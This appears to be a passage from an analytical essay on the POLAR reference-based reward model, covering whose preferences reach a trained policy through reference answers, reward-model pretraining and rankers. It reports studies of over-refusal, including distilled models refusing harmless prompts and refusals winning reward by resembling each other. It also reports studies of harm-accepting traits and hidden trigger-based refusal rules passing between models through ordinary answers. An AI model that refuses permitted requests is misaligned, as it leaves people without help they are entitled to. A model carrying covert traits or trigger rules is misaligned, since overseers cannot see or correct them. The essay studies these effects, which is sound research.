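The conclusion goes furthest beyond the evidence because it treats choosing a source and writing an answer as a single act. Dou and colleagues chose the four models and could have used others, but they didn't choose what o1 would write about abortion. The content came from how OpenAI and DeepSeek had trained their models. The word "sets" also implies that nobody else has much influence, but several other groups do.

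### Everyone with a say

| Who | What they influence | In the POLAR experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Makers of the language model that became the reward model | The associations that the reward model starts with | The InternLM project |
| Whoever chooses the model pool | How much each kind of difference between answers counts | POLAR's developers, who chose 184 policies |
| People who rank answers | What counts as nearly as good as the best answer | Company staff, on 150,000 prompts |
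| Whoever chooses the training prompts | Which subjects the reward covers | POLAR's developers, using mostly public collections |
| Whoever chooses the source of the references | Whose answers the policy should approach | POLAR's developers, who chose four models |
| The reference's author | Position, content, form and tone on one prompt | One of the four models |
| Makers of the initial policy | Which answers are common enough for training to strengthen | The makers of InternLM3, Llama and Qwen2.5 |

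A developer who downloads POLAR can change the choices in the top three rows only by retraining the reward model, and those choices affect every prompt. The references are much easier to change, but each one directly affects only its own prompt.

The choice of prompts also affects which preferences the policy learns, though this is easy to overlook. If no prompt in the collection is about elections, no reference covers them, and the policy's answers about elections stay mostly the same, apart from whatever carries over from training on other subjects.

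On open-ended prompts with many good answers, the reference's author probably has the most influence. On factual prompts, the staff who do the ranking and the reward model's knowledge can limit the author's influence. This judgment is based on a handful of published scores, and a larger set could change it.

### A political question

Suppose the prompt is "Should the voting age be 16?", and the policy sometimes argues for the change, sometimes against it, and sometimes gives both sides. If the reference gives both sides, the balanced answer should score highest. If the reference is an essay in favour, answers in favour should score highest, and the balanced answer would probably come second because it contains some of the same arguments.

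If the ranking staff preferred balanced answers on such topics, POLAR might score a balanced answer well even against a partisan reference. But the reference probably matters more here than it did for "strawberry", because the reward model can count the r's in a word but can't calculate what the voting age should be.

Someone writing a neutral reference still has to choose which arguments to include, which to put first, and whether the question deserves two sides at all. Most people would not want a two-sided answer about whether vaccines cause autism, but they disagree about which other questions should be treated the same way.

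The reference also shows preferences that its author may never have considered. Someone who cares only about balance still has to write at some length and in some tone, with or without headings, and POLAR may reward responses for matching all of these features. The author of a rubric can ask for balance without specifying the others.

### A borderline request

Suppose someone asks how much paracetamol is dangerous. One model refuses and gives a helpline number. Another states the dose, describes the symptoms of an overdose and urges the person to call a doctor. The policy learns to refuse or to answer the question depending on which response is the reference. Such prompts are not rare in POLAR's data, because one of its main sources, HH-RLHF, includes conversations where people tried to get harmful answers.

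If some references refuse and others help, refusing may have an unfair advantage. Refusals are short and tend to resemble one another more than helpful answers do, so a policy can nearly match one without seeing it. Suppose a refusal scores −1 against a refusing reference, a helpful answer scores −6 against a helpful one, and any mismatch scores −10. These numbers are invented, though in the range of the "strawberry" scores. If 40% of the references refuse, refusing averages −6.4 and helping averages −7.6, so the policy would learn to refuse even though most of the references help. With these numbers, refusing scores higher once 31% of the references refuse.

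If a policy can predict from the prompt whether the reference is a refusal, it can learn to refuse only those prompts. It can't predict this from the prompt when the reference's source is random.

### Four developers and a random draw

Suppose the references are drawn at random from four developers' models. On a certain kind of political question, three of the models give both sides and the fourth takes a position. Is the result a compromise among the four developers?

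Suppose an answer that matches the reference in this respect scores 5 points more than one that doesn't, about the gap between the two correct forms in the "strawberry" example. Three references in four are balanced, so balanced answers lead by $0.75 \times 5 - 0.25 \times 5 = 2.5$ points on average. If the policy starts evenly split, the exact solution of the penalised objective gives balanced answers 92% of the time with $\beta = 1$ and over 99% with $\beta = 0.5$, well above their 75% share of the references.

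If the models split evenly, with two giving both sides and two taking a position, neither kind of answer has a lead, so the policy keeps whatever habit it started with. The makers of the initial policy then set the preference.

A real compromise might give both sides and then lean gently to one. To win when the references are evenly split, it would have to lose less than half of the 5 points against each kind of reference. Whether it does depends on how quickly the score falls as an answer moves away from the reference. POLAR's published examples include no contested question.

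Chance matters too, because each prompt's reference is drawn only once. If the dataset has a single prompt on a topic, the dissenting developer supplies its reference one time in four. With five prompts, the dissenter supplies most of the references about 10% of the time, and with 25 prompts about 0.3% of the time. The outcome therefore depends partly on chance for rare topics and is close to majority rule for common ones.

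POLAR's references came from two developers in roughly equal shares. Suppose their models disagree about something that comes up in 100 prompts. More than a third of the time, the references for those prompts will split 55 to 45 or more unevenly by chance. A 55 to 45 split gives one side a lead of half a point in reward, enough to move an evenly split policy to favoring that side 62% of the time with $\beta = 1$ and above 99% with $\beta = 0.1$. A single pass over the data might not move the policy that far, but when the penalty $\beta$ is small, even a slight chance imbalance in the references can determine which developer's model the policy follows.

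Some experimental evidence supports this picture. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) took survey questions on which two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, give different majority answers. They trained three language models on mixtures of the two groups' answers, varying one group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. On the questions covered in training, the models favoured the larger group by more than its share of the data. The effect was weakest when the last training stage was reinforcement learning, and it largely disappeared when the models reasoned before answering.

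An even mixture usually produced a model that sided with each group about equally often. But the measure counts how many answers match each group, so a model can score as perfectly even without taking a moderate position on any question, by siding with Democrats on half of them and Republicans on the rest.

Liu and colleagues also trained models that already favoured one party. Further supervised training on an even mixture removed the preference. Direct Preference Optimization on an even mixture left the models close to where they had started, and for some models, no mixture restored an even balance once the training included reinforcement learning. The study used multiple-choice answers and did not test POLAR, but its results fit the calculation in which evenly split references leave the initial policy's preferences in place.

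### How much the source of a reference matters

Which model writes the reference matters a lot when the measure of similarity is crude. Chang and colleagues used references from different models and measured how often BLEU, which counts shared wording, agreed with people's choices between two chatbots' answers. With references from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o, BLEU agreed with people over 72% of the time. With references from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, it agreed 60.9% of the time, which is worse than always picking the longer answer.

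A model that writes good answers can still be a poor reference author. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is stronger than GPT-4o on many tests, reached only 69.5%, probably because its references were 4.5 times as long as the answers being judged. Claude's were 1.6 times as long. Someone who chose Gemini for its knowledge would have set a preference about length without meaning to.

Chang and colleagues had to drop 11 of the 900 prompts because some of the models refused to answer them. That was reasonable for their purpose, but it removed the cases in which the models disagreed about whether to help.

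The source of the reference matters less when a capable language model makes the comparison. Shi and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-70B as a judge with references from different models. Its average accuracy over four datasets was 85.6% with references by GPT-4o, 83.4% with references by the much weaker Tulu-2-7B and 83.2% with no reference. A judge can draw on its own knowledge when the reference is poor, but then the reference's author has less control over the verdict.

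When Shi and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with references written by GPT-4o mini instead of DeepSeek-V3, its AlpacaEval score was 44.4 instead of 73.1, but its Arena-Hard score hardly changed (58.3 instead of 58.7). Most of the AlpacaEval gap was already there after the first stage, in which the model learned to reproduce the references, so the gap is weak evidence about references used only for scoring.

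References by GPT-4o also raised how often any two of the 11 judges picked the same answer, from 76.6% to 81.4% on average. The judges might have become more accurate, or they might all have picked up GPT-4o's biases. A rough calculation suggests they became more accurate. Their average accuracy rose from 73.7% without a reference to 79.1% with one. If their errors were independent, that improvement would raise agreement between two average judges from 61.2% to 66.9%. This 5.7-point rise is larger than the 4.8 points observed. The judges clearly share many errors, since they agree far more often than independent judges would, but the references don't seem to have added to those shared errors.

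The calculation provides little evidence about contested questions because the datasets mostly leave them out. In one dataset, Shi and colleagues kept only the pairs on which all the annotators agreed, and in another they left out some of the more subjective tasks, so the calculation could have missed a shared political bias.

### Values that pass through ordinary answers

In the examples so far, the author's preferences are visible in the reference, which either takes a position or refuses. Studies of distillation suggest that a model's tendencies can also pass to another model through answers unrelated to those tendencies.

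*Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026) trained two versions of Qwen3-32B, one to accept a risk of harm to people in pursuit of a business goal and the other to avoid it. Both versions then answered ordinary science and reasoning questions. The team trained smaller models on these answers, using only questions that both versions could answer correctly, and measured how often the smaller models avoided harm in a separate set of business scenarios.

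In a second experiment, the smaller models wrote their own answers, and a fixed teacher only scored them.

| What the smaller model learned from | Smaller model | Harm-avoiding teacher | Harm-accepting teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher's answers | Qwen2.5-7B | 58.7% | 31.0% |
| The teacher's answers | Granite-4.1-8B | 51.5% | 28.1% |
| The teacher's scores only | Qwen2.5-7B | 35.8% | 28.4% |
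| The teacher's scores only | Granite-4.1-8B | 42.5% | 33.4% |

The gaps were large when the models learned from the text, and smaller but still statistically significant when they learned from scores. The effect was weaker and less regular with teachers based on a Mistral model. Two refusal benchmarks showed no consistent pattern, so answers to science questions didn't reliably pass on a tendency to refuse.

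Liu and colleagues found the same kind of transfer for political and other values. They had models with opposite preferences answer questions on common sense, general knowledge and arithmetic, then trained smaller models on the answers. The smaller models leaned the same way as their teachers in every average they report, whether by question type, model or groups compared.

*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) reports that models trained on text from teacher models inherited the teachers' broad traits, but little of their hidden rule to refuse whenever a trigger appeared. This suggests that references would pass on an author's general habits more easily than its rarely used rules.

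Distillation can also unintentionally change how often a model refuses. In one test in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), distilled models refused 32% of harmless prompts about ethics, compared with 0.52% for ordinary instruction-tuned models. The comparison doesn't show that the teacher refused the same prompts, so the training itself could be the cause.

None of these studies tested POLAR, whose reward carries much less information. Tang and Yen's scoring teachers compared their own probabilities with the smaller model's, whereas POLAR gives one number for a whole answer and has no access to the reference author's probabilities. However, POLAR learned in pretraining to detect small traits that distinguish one model's writing from another's. A good test would adapt Tang and Yen's design by training the same policy with POLAR twice on the same science questions, using the harm-avoiding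 model's answers as references in one run and the harm-accepting model's in the other.

### What the reward model brings with it

A reward model can favor some answers before anyone supplies a reference. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson et al., 2026) used ten leading reward models to score every word in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Reward models built on Google's Gemma gave higher ranks to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends", while those built on Meta's Llama gave higher ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills". The underlying language models differed in the same way.

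The team then trained its own reward models from Llama and Gemma, using the same preference data and settings. The gap narrowed early in training and then persisted. In these experiments, it took about 100,000 preference pairs or more to reduce it substantially. Even 100,000 pairs did not close the gap between reward models based on Qwen and those based on Llama or Gemma.

POLAR started from an InternLM2.5 model, which Christian and colleagues didn't study. POLAR's 150,000 ranked examples are above their rough threshold, but that threshold comes from small reward models without references and only one pair of values. POLAR's long pretraining on policy discrimination might have weakened what it inherited from InternLM2.5, or replaced it with something else.

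Their method would suit POLAR well. Someone could use "Freedom" as the reference answer to the question about the greatest thing ever, score all the other words, and then repeat this with "Love" as the reference. If words about relationships score highest only in the second run, the reference sets the preference. If "family" scores higher than "success" in both runs, the reward model has a preference that didn't come from the reference.

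### Can people take control of the references?

A defender of POLAR could point out that people shape every reward. Contractors' judgments determine what an ordinary reward model favours, and somebody has to write a rubric. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks references introduce human or corporate influence into a process that was free of it, but a weaker one to the argument itself, which is only that the influence remains.

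Contractors who compare two answers know that their task is to express a preference, and a reward model combines the judgments of many contractors. GPT-4o was only answering a prompt, and its answer became the standard for that prompt without anyone comparing it with another answer.

An advantage of references is that people can inspect and change them. An ordinary reward model's preferences are spread over billions of weights, and changing how it scores answers about the voting age usually means collecting new data and retraining it. With POLAR, a developer can read the reference and edit or replace it without affecting other prompts. This makes a reference more like a rubric than a set of preference labels.

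The advantage exists only if somebody uses it, and reading all 1.25 million of POLAR's references at one per minute would take one person about ten years of full-time work. A developer could more realistically search for prompts about politics, medicine or self-harm, read a sample of their references, and make sure the references in each group come from a consistent source.

Reading the answers also can't reveal everything. In Tang and Yen's study, the answers were correct and contained no harmful requests or refusals. The two sets of students still differed after another model paraphrased the answers. Leaving out the roughly 2% of tokens on which the two teachers would have diverged reduced the difference by 59% for Granite and 29% for Qwen, but finding those tokens requires both teachers.

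People can write the references themselves. Chang and colleagues drew their training prompts from a pool in which people had already written 45.2% of the references. Shi and colleagues tried a less laborious option, in which one of the team edited the references for 23 difficult prompts where GPT-4o, as the judge, had made mistakes. The editor did not look at the answers being compared. GPT-4o's accuracy on that dataset rose from 86.8% to 88.4%. If the percentages cover all 319 pairs, the edits corrected about five verdicts, so the judge still made many of the same mistakes.

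POLAR's training on human rankings may make it give lower scores to responses that match a bad reference. But the people who did the ranking would then have some influence over which references work, including ones chosen deliberately. If a hospital wanted its assistant to be unusually terse, or to refuse questions that most people think harmless, POLAR might also give lower scores to responses that matched those references.

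### Several references, and borrowed ones

Using several references per prompt makes the preferences depend less on which reference happened to be drawn. Shi and colleagues had their judges compare each pair of answers once per reference, then took a majority vote. Average accuracy was 81.4% with one reference, 82.2% with three and 82.3% with five. Putting three references into one prompt worked worse than using one reference.

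Annotators mostly agreed on these questions. On a contested question, choosing how to combine references becomes a choice about values. Suppose three sources refuse the paracetamol question and one answers it. A majority vote rewards refusing. Scoring each answer against its closest reference treats both responses as acceptable, so the policy keeps its initial habit. BLEU pools the wording of all the references, so an answer that combines a stock refusal with the dose could earn credit for both parts, although none of the four sources would have written it.

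Borrowing references from similar prompts, as Dou and colleagues did in their early trials, would save work, but it would also give more influence to the people who trained the reward model. A borrowed solution to a different equation can show how to set out the steps but can't supply the result, so the reward model has to judge the result by itself.

Borrowing references from similar prompts might let people regain some control on open-ended prompts. A developer could carefully write a few hundred reference answers, few enough for a committee to read and debate. An even-handed answer about the voting age could then serve as the reference for questions about rent control or the death penalty. But someone would still have to decide which questions are alike, and grouping vaccine safety with the voting age would reward false balance. Dou and colleagues give no results for prompts of this kind.

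### Permission to use the answers

Whether a developer can use references from another company's model also depends on that company's terms. When Dou and colleagues released POLAR in 2025, OpenAI's terms barred customers from using its models' output to develop competing models, while DeepSeek had released R1 under the MIT licence and explicitly allowed others to train models on its output. A policy trained with POLAR never reads the reference, but its reward depends on the reference, so it would be hard to argue that training doesn't use the output. Terms change and can differ between a chat service and downloadable weights, so a developer needs to check the current terms for each source.

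A developer who dropped GPT-4o and o1 because of their licences would be left with references from DeepSeek alone, which would also change whose habits the policy learns.
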